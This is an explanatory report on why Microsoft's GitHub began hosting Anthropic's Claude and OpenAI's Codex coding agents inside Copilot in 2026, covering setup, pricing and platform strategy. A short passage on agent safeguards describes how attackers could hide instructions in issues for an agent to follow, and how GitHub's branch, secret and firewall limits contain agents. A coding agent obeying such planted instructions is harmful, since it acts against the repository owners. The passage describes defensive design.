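# Why Microsoft's GitHub opened Agent HQ to rival coding agents in February 2026

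## GitHub, Copilot and the competition among coding agents up to early 2026

On 4 February 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and work on code, began running two other companies' coding agents inside GitHub Copilot, its paid AI subscription. They were Claude, from the AI lab Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both were available alongside Copilot's own agent and required no extra subscription, according to the launch notice from GitHub (2026). In *Pick your agent*, GitHub's longer accompanying post, chief product officer Mario Rodriguez wrote that the company was working with Google, Cognition (the startup behind the agent Devin) and Elon Musk's xAI to add more agents.

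### Repositories, issues and pull requests

Suppose a small company keeps the code for its online shop in a GitHub repository, which also stores the history of every change. A customer complains that the shop applies a discount code twice, and someone on the team files an issue, which is a report of a bug or task attached to the repository. A programmer fixes the calculation on a separate copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows colleagues which lines would be removed and added. A colleague asks for an automatic test that enters the discount code twice. The programmer adds it, the colleague approves, and the team merges the change into the shop's main code.

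The team can also assign the same issue to an agent. Every issue has a menu for assigning it, and since February 2026 that menu has included Claude and Codex as well as Copilot for customers who enable the new agents. If someone picks Claude, it submits a draft pull request, and the colleague who wants the extra test asks for it in a comment addressed to @claude. The team can also assign all three agents to the issue and compare the results. Reviewers treat the change as they would a human programmer's work.

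GitHub makes its money from services around this cycle. Thomas Dohmke, then its chief executive, described several in a farewell letter that GitHub published in August 2025. Actions runs a project's tests and builds automatically, and customers were using 3 billion minutes of it a month. Advanced Security finds vulnerabilities and helps to fix them. Copilot, the AI product, has a free plan, paid Pro and Pro+ plans for individuals, and paid Business and Enterprise plans for organisations.

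On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said GitHub had more than 180 million developers, who had merged over 500 million pull requests in the past year, and that Copilot had 26 million users (Microsoft, 2025). On the January 2026 call, he said Copilot had 4.7 million paid subscribers, up 75% from a year earlier (Microsoft, 2026). The subscriber count is more useful here because Nadella did not say how active a person has to be to count as a user, and because the February launch was only for paying customers.

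### Models and agents

A model is the trained AI system that produces text and code. To open a file or run a test, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. A coding agent is a model in a harness, working through a programming task over many steps. It reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Two agents built on the same model can produce quite different work, because the harness determines what the model sees and what it can do.

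The product names blur this distinction between models and agents. Codex was at first a model. When GitHub (2021) introduced Copilot, it said the product ran on OpenAI Codex, a system that OpenAI had trained on a large amount of public source code. Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI reused the name four years later for an agent. That agent ran on a model called codex-1. "Claude" is likewise both Anthropic's family of models and GitHub's label for Anthropic's agent, and "Copilot" can mean the subscription or GitHub's own agent within it. Below, "Claude" and "Codex" refer to the agents unless the text says "model".

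Claude models reached Copilot long before the Claude agent did. GitHub announced them in October 2024 at Universe, its annual conference, and the rollout began on 29 October, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GitHub Copilot* (2024). GitHub's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now available to all Copilot users* (2024) reports that every Copilot customer could use the model by 1 November, though in companies an administrator had to allow it first. Dohmke's GitHub post, *Bringing developer choice to Copilot*, also announced Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and two newer OpenAI models. Until then Copilot had run on a succession of OpenAI models, from Codex through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

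By February 2026, Copilot customers had been able to choose a Claude model for fifteen months, but the model worked inside GitHub's software, where they could swap it for another. That month, GitHub began letting outside products, which it calls partner agents, serve as the agent itself. It had mostly kept that role for its own product. The only earlier exception was the Codex agent, which Pro+ subscribers could use from late October 2025 in VS Code Insiders, the test version of Microsoft's code editor.

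### From Copilot to Claude Code

GitHub released the first Copilot as a technical preview on 29 June 2021. It was an autocomplete tool that read the code around the cursor and suggested the next line or a whole function. Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at RedMonk, a research firm that follows software developers, describes what happened next in *AI Tooling, Evolution and The Promiscuity of Modern Developers* (2025). He starts from two old rules of the trade, that developers stay loyal to their tools and that they don't pay for them.

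Copilot showed that developers would pay for an AI coding tool, and within two years it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Cursor, a code editor built around AI by a startup, reached the same rate in twelve months, reportedly with no marketing. Many of its users had come from Copilot, although most people had expected developers to stay with Copilot because they already liked GitHub.

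O'Grady gives several reasons why developers switch between coding tools. Leaving an editor used to mean losing the benefit of years spent learning its keyboard shortcuts, but shortcuts matter much less when developers make requests in plain English. The new tools also differ from each other far more than old editors did, which makes trying another one worthwhile. Finally, paid plans come with an allowance of AI use, and developers who run through it move to whichever tool still has credit left.

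He later dated this turnover in RedMonk's *GitHub in 2025* (2025). By his account, Copilot led for about a year before ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that could also write code, arrived in November 2022. ChatGPT then led for a year before Cursor arrived in October 2023, and Cursor led for a year before Windsurf, another AI code editor, arrived in November 2024.

This is an analyst's reading of the market, and O'Grady does not count the developers who switched. Cursor's faster growth is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cursor was selling to developers who were already used to paying for a coding assistant because of Copilot. Some developers were also adding tools rather than replacing them, and O'Grady himself describes developers who use several on one application. GitHub is a RedMonk customer, while Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI were not when he wrote. That would more likely bias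 him towards GitHub than against it, so his conclusion that Copilot could not count on loyalty deserves some weight. He adds that the disloyalty "cuts both ways", and that a tool that has lost users can win them back.

In 2025 the competition moved from autocomplete and chat to agents. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, on 24 February (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). OpenAI followed on 16 May with the new Codex, which *Introducing Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) described as a cloud-based agent that can work on many tasks in parallel. It went first to subscribers on ChatGPT's more expensive plans and reached the cheaper Plus plan on 3 June. GitHub had agents of its own by that summer. Dohmke's letter mentions one that works alongside the programmer in VS Code and another that works on a task independently on GitHub.

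These releases made OpenAI and Anthropic competitors of GitHub as well as suppliers. Copilot depended on their models, and both companies were now selling agents that did the same job.

The agents were also getting much better. Six days after the February launch, O'Grady called them "extraordinarily capable" in RedMonk's *Besieged* (2026). He wrote that early predictions limiting AI to the routine scaffolding of a program had been wrong, and that a growing number of serious developers were discussing, and in many cases shipping, code that no human had reviewed.

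### GitHub's place inside Microsoft

Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018 and ran it as a separate subsidiary with its own chief executive until the second half of 2025. On 11 August 2025 Dohmke, chief executive since 2021, announced that he was leaving to found another company but would stay until the end of the year to help with the transition. Microsoft did not plan to name a successor, according to an Axios report cited the same day in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025).

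GitHub's remaining leaders would instead report more directly to CoreAI, a Microsoft division created in January 2025, as ITPro's *What Thomas Dohmke’s departure means for GitHub* explained. CoreAI builds Microsoft's AI platform and developer tools, and is led by Jay Parikh, a former Facebook executive. Sources' *Microsoft's agent platform play*, a newsletter report from the week of the Universe conference in October 2025, put his group at roughly 10,000 people and described his task as rethinking everything Microsoft offers for building AI applications. Jared Palmer had joined GitHub as a senior vice president only days before the conference, from the web-development company Vercel.

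At Universe, O'Grady found Microsoft's people much more visible than in earlier years. He thought GitHub and Microsoft were becoming "more closely intertwined", which he saw as a source of money and corporate customers but also of risk. *GitHub Universe 2025* (2025), from the market research firm Forrester, described a leadership that mixed Microsoft veterans, long-time GitHub staff and newcomers. Forrester's analysts thought Microsoft was settling on a single platform for developers, with GitHub and VS Code at the core. By the February launch, GitHub had no chief executive of its own, and the decision to open Copilot to rivals was made within a Microsoft division.

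### Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft also had money in both of the companies whose agents it let in, though in very different amounts.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in July 2019 with a $1 billion commitment. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment, which press reports put at around $10 billion. Nadella has said that "GitHub is where that billion to ten billion happened", meaning that Copilot's early success on an OpenAI model persuaded him to invest far more.

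The terms between Microsoft and OpenAI at the time of the launch came from an agreement of 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth about $135 billion. It had rights to OpenAI's models and products, except consumer hardware, through 2032. Outside developers using OpenAI's programming interface would reach its models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had achieved "artificial general intelligence". OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

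OpenAI was by then a major Microsoft customer. In January 2026 Microsoft had $625 billion of contracted business that it had not yet booked as revenue, and chief financial officer Amy Hood told investors that about 45% of it (some $280 billion) came from OpenAI. A joint statement with OpenAI on 27 February confirmed that the October terms still held (Microsoft, 2026), but they no longer hold in full because the two companies have since amended their agreement, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April.

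Microsoft's tie to Anthropic was newer and much smaller. Copilot had added Claude models in 2024 without Microsoft investing in Anthropic, and the models first ran on the cloud of Microsoft's competitor Amazon. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it would also use Claude models in its Office software. On 18 November, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Microsoft also promised to keep Claude available across its Copilot products, including GitHub Copilot, but the promise did not mention partner agents.

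The $5 billion is a maximum, and even the full amount would be less than 4% of the value of the OpenAI stake. On the day of the launch, LeadDev's *Why Microsoft engineers are using Claude Code* (2026) quoted a Microsoft spokesperson who still called OpenAI the company's "primary partner and model provider on frontier models".

### From announcement to launch

GitHub had promised the February launch more than three months earlier, under the name Agent HQ. The name covers its plan, and the tools that go with it, for running and managing many companies' coding agents on GitHub. The main dates are these:

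- **28 October 2025.** GitHub announces Agent HQ at Universe in San Francisco. GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025) promises agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI "over the coming months" as part of paid Copilot subscriptions. Codex becomes available to Pro+ subscribers in VS Code Insiders the same week. Microsoft and OpenAI publish their new agreement on the same day.
- **18 November 2025.** Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announce their partnership.
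- **28 January 2026.** Nadella describes Agent HQ to investors as "the organizing layer for all coding agents" and names the same five companies.
- **4 February 2026.** Claude and Codex go into public preview, a trial release open to customers, on GitHub's website, in its mobile app and in VS Code. Only Copilot Pro+ and Copilot Enterprise customers have access.
- **26 February 2026.** GitHub (2026) extends access to Copilot Pro and Copilot Business.

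## How a rival agent runs inside GitHub and what it costs

Claude and Codex are off by default on these plans. GitHub explained at the launch that individual subscribers open the settings for Copilot's coding agent, choose the repositories that agents may work in, and turn on Claude, Codex or both. In a company, an administrator must enable an agent for both the enterprise, which is the top-level account, and the organisation, which is the account that owns a team's repositories. A company with several organisations can therefore allow Claude in one and block it in another.

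Turning on an agent also installs a GitHub App, which has its own identity and permissions on GitHub. Claude's app is named "anthropic code agent" and Codex's is named "openai code agent", according to GitHub's documentation page *About third-party coding agents* as of June 2026. The apps' actions appear in the audit log, but the apps do not appear in the account's list of installed apps.

### From assignment to merge

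In the online shop example, a developer assigns the issue about the discount code to Claude and goes back to other work. If there were no issue, the developer could choose an agent and type a request in the repository's Agents tab or GitHub's phone app. If a colleague had already opened a pull request, the developer could bring in an agent by mentioning @claude or @codex in a comment.

Only people with permission to change the repository can start this work, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. This training page covers the version of GitHub's Copilot agent that runs on remote machines rather than in the developer's editor. GitHub's documentation states that partner agents have the same protections and limitations, so the safeguards for Copilot's agent are a good guide to those for Claude and Codex.

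GitHub then starts an agent session. Claude reads the issue, finds the code that calculates the discount, edits it and runs the tests. The developer can watch this in a live log. If the log shows Claude rewriting the whole checkout page, the developer can send a steering message to correct it without stopping the run, or move the session to their own computer and continue there. GitHub described both options in its documentation for the February launch.

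By June, GitHub was also scanning the agent's code for security problems before the pull request was final. CodeQL checks for known kinds of vulnerability, and another tool checks for passwords and keys the agent may have left in the code. If the agent has added an outside software package, GitHub checks it against a database of malware and serious flaws. GitHub tries to fix any problems it finds, and customers do not need an Advanced Security licence for any of this.

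When Claude finishes, it submits its draft pull request and asks the developer to review it. Claude makes any requested changes in the same pull request. If the repository's rules require an approval before merging, someone other than the developer who gave Claude the task must provide it.

As another check, the shop's own Actions workflows, which build and test the software, do not run on the agent's change until someone with write access clicks a button to allow them. A workflow can have access to passwords and publish software to customers, so a bad change that triggered one could do damage before anyone had read it.

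### Where the code runs

In a cloud session, the agent works on a temporary machine, which Microsoft's *Understanding and enabling the GitHub Copilot Cloud Agent* describes as an environment powered by GitHub Actions. GitHub counts Claude and Codex sessions against the same Actions minutes, which is consistent with their running there too. Copilot's agent may have moved since. GitHub (2026) announced in August that its cloud agent would move to a faster system called Sandbox no earlier than 28 September, and did not mention partner agents.

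When GitHub extended access on 26 February, it said the agent could read the repository's code and history, its issues and pull requests, its written instructions and policies, and Copilot Memory, a store of context that agents keep from earlier work. In the discount example, an old pull request might explain why someone wrote the calculation in such an odd way, while an agent that sees only the current file would have to guess.

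What it can change is much narrower. Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* sets out the limits for Copilot's agent:

- It can reach only the repository it is working on.
- It can save changes only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/". A branch is a separate line of changes, so the agent cannot write to the project's main code.
- It does not receive the passwords and keys that the project's workflows use, unless someone has put them in a special environment for the agent.
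- A firewall restricts its access to the internet by default, though an administrator can adjust the firewall or turn it off.

GitHub also removes characters that don't show on its pages. Otherwise, an attacker could use them to hide an instruction in an issue, and the agent might follow it without a person ever seeing it. This doesn't stop visible malicious instructions, which is one reason the other limits are needed.

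### Whose harness and whose model

VS Code's *Understand agent harnesses* distinguishes three things that often share one product name: the harness, access to the model, and the environment where the agent runs its commands. A different company can provide each one, and the model and the harness can run in different places.

A partner agent uses the rival's harness but gets access to the model through Copilot. Claude uses Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, and Codex uses OpenAI's Codex SDK. An SDK, or software development kit, is a package of code that lets other companies build on a product. In its notes on VS Code's January release, GitHub (2026) wrote that the Claude agent runs on Anthropic's official SDK and uses Claude models from the customer's Copilot subscription. VS Code (2026) wrote that developers would get the same prompts, tools and overall architecture as in other versions of Claude's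 agent.

This is the practical difference from what Copilot customers could already do. The table compares the older way of using a Claude model with the two ways of running Claude as a partner agent.

| What the developer chooses | Harness | Source of the model | Where commands run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model in Copilot's cloud agent | GitHub's | Copilot subscription | GitHub's temporary machine |
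| The Claude agent, cloud session | Anthropic's | Copilot subscription | GitHub's temporary machine |
| The Claude agent, local session in VS Code | Anthropic's | Copilot subscription | Developer's own computer |

The first two rows can involve the same model and issue, but the two harnesses give the model different instructions, tools for searching files and rules for when to stop.

Local sessions suit work in which the developer and the agent go back and forth. The agent edits the files the developer has open, and colleagues see nothing until the developer shares the result. Cloud sessions suit work that can run unattended, away from the developer's files, and the team can follow it through the issue and the pull request. In February, VS Code also had background sessions, which ran unattended on the developer's machine, but only Copilot's own agent could use them.

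Of the two partner agents, Claude came built into VS Code, while a local Codex session needed OpenAI's own extension, according to VS Code's guide to third-party agents. VS Code has since made the harness an explicit choice. Its *Choose an agent harness* page lists Copilot, Claude and Codex as options and says the editor's older built-in harness will disappear in February 2027.

### Giving the same task to several agents

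GitHub promoted comparing agents as a selling point at the launch. It suggested asking each agent a different question about a change. One would examine the structure of the code and look for side effects, another would look for unusual cases that would break it, and a third would propose the smallest change that keeps existing features working.

The discount bug can serve as an example, with invented findings. The team asks Claude to review the code's structure, and Claude reports that the refund page uses the same calculation, so a careless fix would make refunds wrong. Codex looks for unusual cases and finds that a customer who quickly clicks the button twice can still get two discounts, because the shop handles both clicks before recording either. Copilot proposes a three-line fix that leaves the refund page alone. The team takes Copilot's fix, asks for a further change to handle the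 double click, and adds a test for refunds.

Assigning the whole issue to all three agents is less work to set up, but someone has to read three versions of the same change, and for a small bug that could easily take longer than writing the fix. The agents may also make the same mistakes. If the issue leaves out something important, all three may miss it. GitHub's post included no figures on how often a comparison catches an error that a single agent and a careful reviewer would have missed.

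### The control plane

A company with hundreds of developers needs to know which agents they are running and on what code. GitHub provides this through its control plane, the controls and records that administrators use to manage agents. The control plane was in public preview by the time of GitHub's *November ‘25 enterprise roundup* (2025), and GitHub declared it generally available on 26 February 2026, the same day it brought the partner agents to Business customers.

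The control plane covers permissions and records. Administrators decide which agents the company may use and make a separate decision about models. Claude Fable 5.2, which reached Copilot in November 2026, requires data retention by default, and GitHub (2026) left it off for Business and Enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. A bank might allow Anthropic's agent with an older model but refuse Fable 5.2 because of the retention requirement.

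If a faulty discount calculation reaches customers, the shop can use the records to find out which agent wrote it, who assigned the task and what the agent did along the way. GitHub's *March ‘26 enterprise roundup* (2026) lists detailed session logs among the control plane's features. Administrators can also hand some of the work to colleagues through delegated roles and keep a list of approved MCP servers, which are connectors that give agents access to outside tools and data.

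GitHub said at the launch that administrators could define which agents and models were permitted across the organisation, but that control is incomplete in VS Code. The policies that turn partner agents on and off on GitHub do not apply to local agents in the editor, which have their own settings. Developers on some plans can also sign in to OpenAI's Codex extension with their Copilot account, but Copilot's model policies do not govern which models the extension offers. GitHub's February documentation and the equivalent page from August 2026, *OpenAI Codex*, both describe this exception. A company that wants to ban a particular model therefore has to manage developers' editors as well as its GitHub settings.

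### Rollout and present status

The Codex preview of October 2025 let Pro+ subscribers sign in to OpenAI's extension with their Copilot account, but they could not assign an issue to Codex on GitHub until the February launch. By 26 February, every paid plan included both agents.

Until 14 April, developers who started a session on GitHub's website could choose the agent but not its model. GitHub then offered four models for Claude (Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and the more powerful Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and three for Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4). Each agent could use only its own maker's models. By May, developers could also select "Auto", which lets Copilot choose the model. The June documentation also listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 nano, but no longer listed GPT-5.2-Codex.

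Both agents were still in public preview in June, four months after the launch, though GitHub was already selling access to them. The August documentation still described Codex as a preview, although by then it was available on every paid plan.

### The price in February: one premium request

GitHub charged for AI work in premium requests when the partner agents arrived. Each plan included a monthly allowance, and each session with Claude or Codex used one request.

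The launch notice mentioned only this charge. According to the documentation, the temporary machine also used Actions minutes, which came out of a monthly allowance too. Each message sent to an agent during a session used another premium request. A developer who assigned the discount bug to Claude and sent two corrections would have used three requests. Assigning the bug to all three agents, with no corrections, would have used the same number if Copilot's session was also charged at one request.

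Each session cost one premium request plus its Actions minutes, whether the agent spent ten minutes on a fix or three hours on a rewrite. A May version of GitHub's *About third-party agents* lists both Opus and Sonnet and gives one premium request as the cost of any session. From mid-April, a subscriber could therefore pick the more powerful model for a long task without using more premium requests.

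### The change to AI credits

GitHub replaced premium requests with AI credits on 1 June 2026, having announced the change on 27 April (Foley, 2026, *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June*). Each credit is worth $0.01, and the number a customer spends depends on how much work the model does.

GitHub measures that work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It counts input tokens, output tokens and tokens reused from earlier in the session, then charges the model's published rate. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 arrived in September, for example, GitHub (2026) said it would bill the model at the provider's list price. The cost of a session now depends on its length and the model used. Sessions with partner agents also still use Actions minutes.

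Mario Rodriguez explained in the announcement (GitHub, 2026) that Copilot had grown from an assistant in the editor into a system that could work through a repository for hours, but a quick question and a session of several hours could cost the user the same amount. GitHub had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost", he wrote, meaning the cost of running the trained models. He called the old pricing system "no longer sustainable".

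GitHub had reason to stress its own costs, because it was explaining a change that would raise some customers' bills. But its other actions that month support the explanation. A week earlier it had temporarily restricted individual plans and stopped letting new Business customers sign up on its website. It said these measures would protect reliability and performance while it prepared for the new billing. Sign-ups for Business and Enterprise customers paying by card or PayPal began to reopen only on 1 September, with stricter account checks and payment in advance for each user. GitHub probably turned away new customers for four months because it was short of money, computing power or both.

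The monthly plan prices stayed the same, and each plan now included credits worth as much as the subscription. Companies could pool their credits, so developers could use credits their colleagues had left unused. Existing business customers received larger allowances from June to August, at $30 a month per user on Business and $70 on Enterprise.

In return, customers lost the option to keep working on a cheaper model after running out of premium requests. Users who run out of credits now have to buy more or wait, and in a company, that depends on the administrator's budget. Annual Pro and Pro+ subscribers could keep premium requests until their plans expired, but GitHub raised the number of requests it charged them for using certain models.

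GitHub had originally described one request per session as the price "during public preview". In the end the preview outlasted the price.

### A hypothetical session under both systems

Suppose Claude works on a difficult issue for two hours and uses $2.00 of model computation at list prices, and the developer sends no steering messages. The $2.00 figure is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The example leaves out Actions minutes, which the customer had to cover under both systems.

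In February this session cost the developer one premium request. Since June it has cost 200 credits, because it uses $2.00 of computation and each credit is worth $0.01. A shorter session that used $0.10 of computation would also have cost one request in February, but would now cost 10 credits.

The next table shows how many $2.00 sessions each plan's included credits would cover under the terms GitHub announced for June, excluding the temporary summer allowances.

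| Plan | Monthly price | Included credits | Whole $2.00 sessions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Pro+ | $39 | 3,900 | 19 |
| Business | $19 per user | 1,900 | 9 |
| Enterprise | $39 per user | 3,900 | 19 |

On the Pro plan, five of these sessions use $10 of computation, which is the whole monthly price. Under the old system, a subscriber with enough requests left could run twenty sessions, using $40 of computation, without paying more than the $10 subscription. GitHub had to cover the remaining $30 from the fees of customers who used less, or from its own funds and Microsoft's. Under the new system, the included credits cover the first five sessions, and the subscriber pays $30 for the other fifteen.

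GitHub's actual loss on such a customer may have been less than $30. Large buyers often pay less than list price, and Microsoft has its own rights to OpenAI's models, so a Codex session may have cost it mainly the computing. GitHub still bore the risk of long sessions. It had opened Copilot to two more agents built for long tasks while charging the same price regardless of session length, and for the first four months developers had little financial reason to keep sessions short.

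Since June the customer has carried that risk. Comparing three agents on one issue now costs whatever all three use, which could be $6.00 for a task like the one above. Allowances had changed by late October, when a $10 Pro subscription came with $15 of credits (Cross, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Gains Autonomous Agent Capabilities*), enough for seven of the hypothetical sessions. The same article lists a Max plan for heavy users, which costs $100 a month and includes $200 of credits.

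### Copilot without a separate subscription

On 28 October 2026 GitHub went further and made the Copilot subscription optional for some of its largest customers. Companies on GitHub Enterprise, the plan for hosting and managing code, can now use every Copilot feature and pay only for the credits they consume, where previously they also had to buy Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise (Constantin, 2026, *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests*). GitHub offered this through its sales team at first, with self-service to follow, and let companies keep their existing Copilot plans.

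If "every feature" includes the partner agents, a company can now run Claude or Codex on its GitHub issues without buying a single Copilot seat. The hypothetical session would still cost 200 credits, so a developer who ran three in a month would cost the company $6.00. A Copilot Enterprise seat on the June terms would have cost $39, and the remaining $33 of credits would have gone to colleagues or gone unused. If most of a company's developers use agents only occasionally, giving all of them access is now much cheaper.

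## GitHub's case: remain the place where development happens, whichever agent wins

GitHub's executives said they were hosting rival agents because they expected developers to keep switching agents, while the code those agents wrote would still end up in a repository where people had to review it. If every popular agent worked on GitHub, the company would gain from whichever one developers preferred, even if it wasn't Copilot.

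### What the executives said

Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, gave the fullest account in The New Stack's *GitHub Doubles Down on Openness for Its Next Chapter* (2025), an interview published the day before Universe opened in October 2025. He described developers who mix tools, using either Copilot with another product or two other products without Copilot. When an employer buys GitHub, he said, its developers have to love using it too, and GitHub would let the tools they preferred work with their data. "Developers will always choose, and fighting that is a losing battle," he said. He did not seem worried about people who picked a competitor, because their code "generally always kind of comes home to GitHub".

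Daigle told CNBC (2025) that each agent had its own way of starting a task, and that GitHub wanted to bring "a little bit of order to the chaos of innovation". Its tool for this was mission control, a screen where a developer can assign tasks to several agents, follow their progress and redirect them. In the post announcing Agent HQ, he complained that AI tools often meant "more context-switching, more babysitting, more subscriptions" (GitHub).

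Jared Palmer told Sources that GitHub should remain "the home where development happens" whatever AI tools people chose, and that this required "a very arms-wide-open ecosystem". Jay Parikh, the head of CoreAI, emphasized speed more. "We need to move faster," he said, and he wanted better tools and more choice for developers. He expected people to spend more time deciding what to build and to leave the coding to agents.

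In GitHub's February launch post, Mario Rodriguez wrote that running agents on GitHub keeps context, history and review attached to the code, so developers don't have to copy text between tools. In the online shop example, a colleague who wonders why Claude changed the discount calculation can look at the issue, the pull request and the agent's session in one place. If the developer had used Claude in a separate app, the colleague might see only the changed lines.

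All of these people were promoting a product, but Satya Nadella gave much the same reasoning under harder questioning about a week after Universe, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, *Satya Nadella*). When they showed him a chart of rivals catching up with Copilot, he replied that the rivals' users were putting their code on GitHub, where people were creating repositories and pull requests at a record rate. He called Agent HQ "the cable TV of all these AI agents", with many companies' agents in one subscription, and said some competitors could "succeed along with us".

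GitHub was still making this case at Universe in October 2026, when it said its VS Code releases gave developers more choice over which models they use and where their agents run (GitHub, 2026). In *GitHub Universe 2026*, Parikh (2026) described the larger ambition of making GitHub the world's most comprehensive "end-to-end software delivery system".

### The platform argument

None of the executives set out the whole argument step by step. Pieced together from their remarks, it has four premises:

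1. **Coding agents change quickly.** The best agent this year may not be the best next year, and nobody knows which company will make the next one.
2. **Code, review and permissions move slowly.** A company can try a new agent in an afternoon, but it keeps its repositories, its review rules and its list of who may change what for years.
3. **Whoever holds the slow part can earn from every agent.** Each agent needs somewhere to read code, run tests and submit changes.
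4. **Excluding popular agents would push work elsewhere.** Developers who want Claude will use it anyway, and may get used to working outside GitHub.

If all four are true, GitHub should host its rivals even when they take tasks away from Copilot's own agent. GitHub loses some revenue with each of those tasks, but it could lose everything a team buys from it if one of the team's developers leaves the platform.

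The argument relies on three ideas from economics. The first is complements, products that are worth more together, like printers and ink. Joel Spolsky's essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002) applied the idea to software. Demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, so a company gains when other firms compete to supply them. Better and cheaper agents produce more code to store, test and scan, and GitHub sells all three services.

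Switching costs are what a customer loses in money, time and disruption by changing supplier. Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) showed how these costs give a seller power over existing customers even when competing products are otherwise identical. The shop can replace Claude with Codex by choosing another name from a menu. It could also quite easily copy its code and the history of changes to another host, because Git, the system that stores them, is open and works anywhere. Moving the old issues, review discussions, automatic tests and permissions is much harder.

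A two-sided platform serves two groups that each want the other to be there, as a payment card serves shoppers and shops. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole found in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003) that such a platform's success depends on how it divides its charges between the two groups, as well as on the total. Agent HQ serves developers and the companies that make agents. Developers are more likely to use it if it offers their preferred agent, and the more developers it has, the more likely agent makers are to join.

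Nadella went further in the Patel interview, saying that a model company can do all the hard work and still suffer a "winner's curse" because a competitor may soon offer something nearly as good. The company that controls the software around the models can then switch to the cheaper one. It also collects the data it needs to train its own model. On this view, hosting rivals could eventually make Microsoft less dependent on them.

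### Do agents really change that fast?

There is good evidence for this premise. According to O'Grady, the leading AI coding tool had changed about once a year since Copilot's debut. Dylan Patel estimated that coding agents' combined annualized revenue grew from about $500 million at the end of 2024, nearly all of it Copilot's, to between $5 billion and $6 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the added revenue went to products that had barely existed at the start of 2025.

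Scott Gainous, vice president of engineering at the hiring-software company Hireology, said his team had used Copilot for a long time but recently paused it after seeing benchmark results for Claude Code. Agent HQ, which hosts Claude, "could very well swing us back", he said in TechTarget's *GitHub Agent HQ opens platform to third-party coding agents*.

Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella what would happen if one company's model learned from every job it did, across the whole economy, and pulled steadily further ahead. Nadella accepted that a single model with all the data would be "game set match", but he didn't expect it, because customers were using more models over time, just as they use different databases for different jobs. GitHub's argument depends on him being right about coding. If one agent became clearly better than the rest and stayed there, its maker could demand better terms from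 GitHub or keep the agent for its own app.

### How slow is the slow part?

Partner agents submit pull requests for review, as programmers have for well over a decade. But the steps before the pull request were already changing. In June 2026, Daigle said in Latent Space's *GitHub's plan for Agents* that a developer with an idea might no longer write an issue to track it and would probably just tell an agent to build it.

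Developers and their agents made 1 billion commits, or saved changes, on GitHub in 2025. By April 2026 they were making about 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Daigle said the growth had exposed new kinds of failure in GitHub's permission system, and that engineers had to rewrite services that had run for 10 or 15 years. In November, the Japanese trade site Cloud Watch (2026) reported that GitHub was overhauling its entire Git infrastructure because of the surge in agents.

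Switching costs keep customers only while staying is tolerable. GitHub had frequent, major outages that annoyed large customers and led Microsoft to apologise, according to Holmes's *Microsoft Executives Sound the Alarm Over GitHub's Eroding AI Lead*. Drew's *Cursor Sees Opening as GitHub Flounders* reported that the maker of the Cursor editor saw an opportunity in these troubles.

Agents may also make it easier to leave GitHub. Dylan Patel told Nadella that the AI labs were training their models to move customers from old systems to new ones. His examples were mainframes and spreadsheets, but an agent that can do that could probably also rewrite a team's automatic tests for another code host. Teams still take longer to move their code and the rules around it than to switch agents, but GitHub can rely on this less than it could in 2025.

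### Can the host earn from every agent?

Besides selling Actions minutes and security scanning, GitHub may be able to charge for the agents themselves. Nadella expects software companies to charge "per user and per agent" because, he reasons, each agent will need a computer, an identity, security controls and a record of what it did, much as an employee does.

Holmes reported that the AI boom had increased GitHub's usage and revenue even though newer coding tools had overtaken it. That is what the platform argument predicts. But more use also raises GitHub's costs. Daigle pointed out that more agents mean more pull requests and test runs, which need more processors, and that GitHub includes many free Actions minutes in its plans.

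Dylan Patel agreed that GitHub would keep growing whichever agent won, but he put that market's growth at perhaps 10% to 20% a year, while revenue from coding agents had grown about tenfold in a year. Over that same year, Microsoft's share of the agent market had fallen from well above half to less than a quarter. Hosting the winning agents is safer than competing with them, but it could leave Microsoft with the smaller business.

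Nadella answered that a smaller share can be worth more if the market is much bigger. He said Microsoft has a lower share of cloud computing than it had of company servers, but the cloud business is far larger. The figures in the interview partly support him, since Copilot's revenue had roughly doubled to about $1 billion a year while its share collapsed. But that revenue came from selling Copilot, so it doesn't show how much GitHub can make by hosting other companies' agents.

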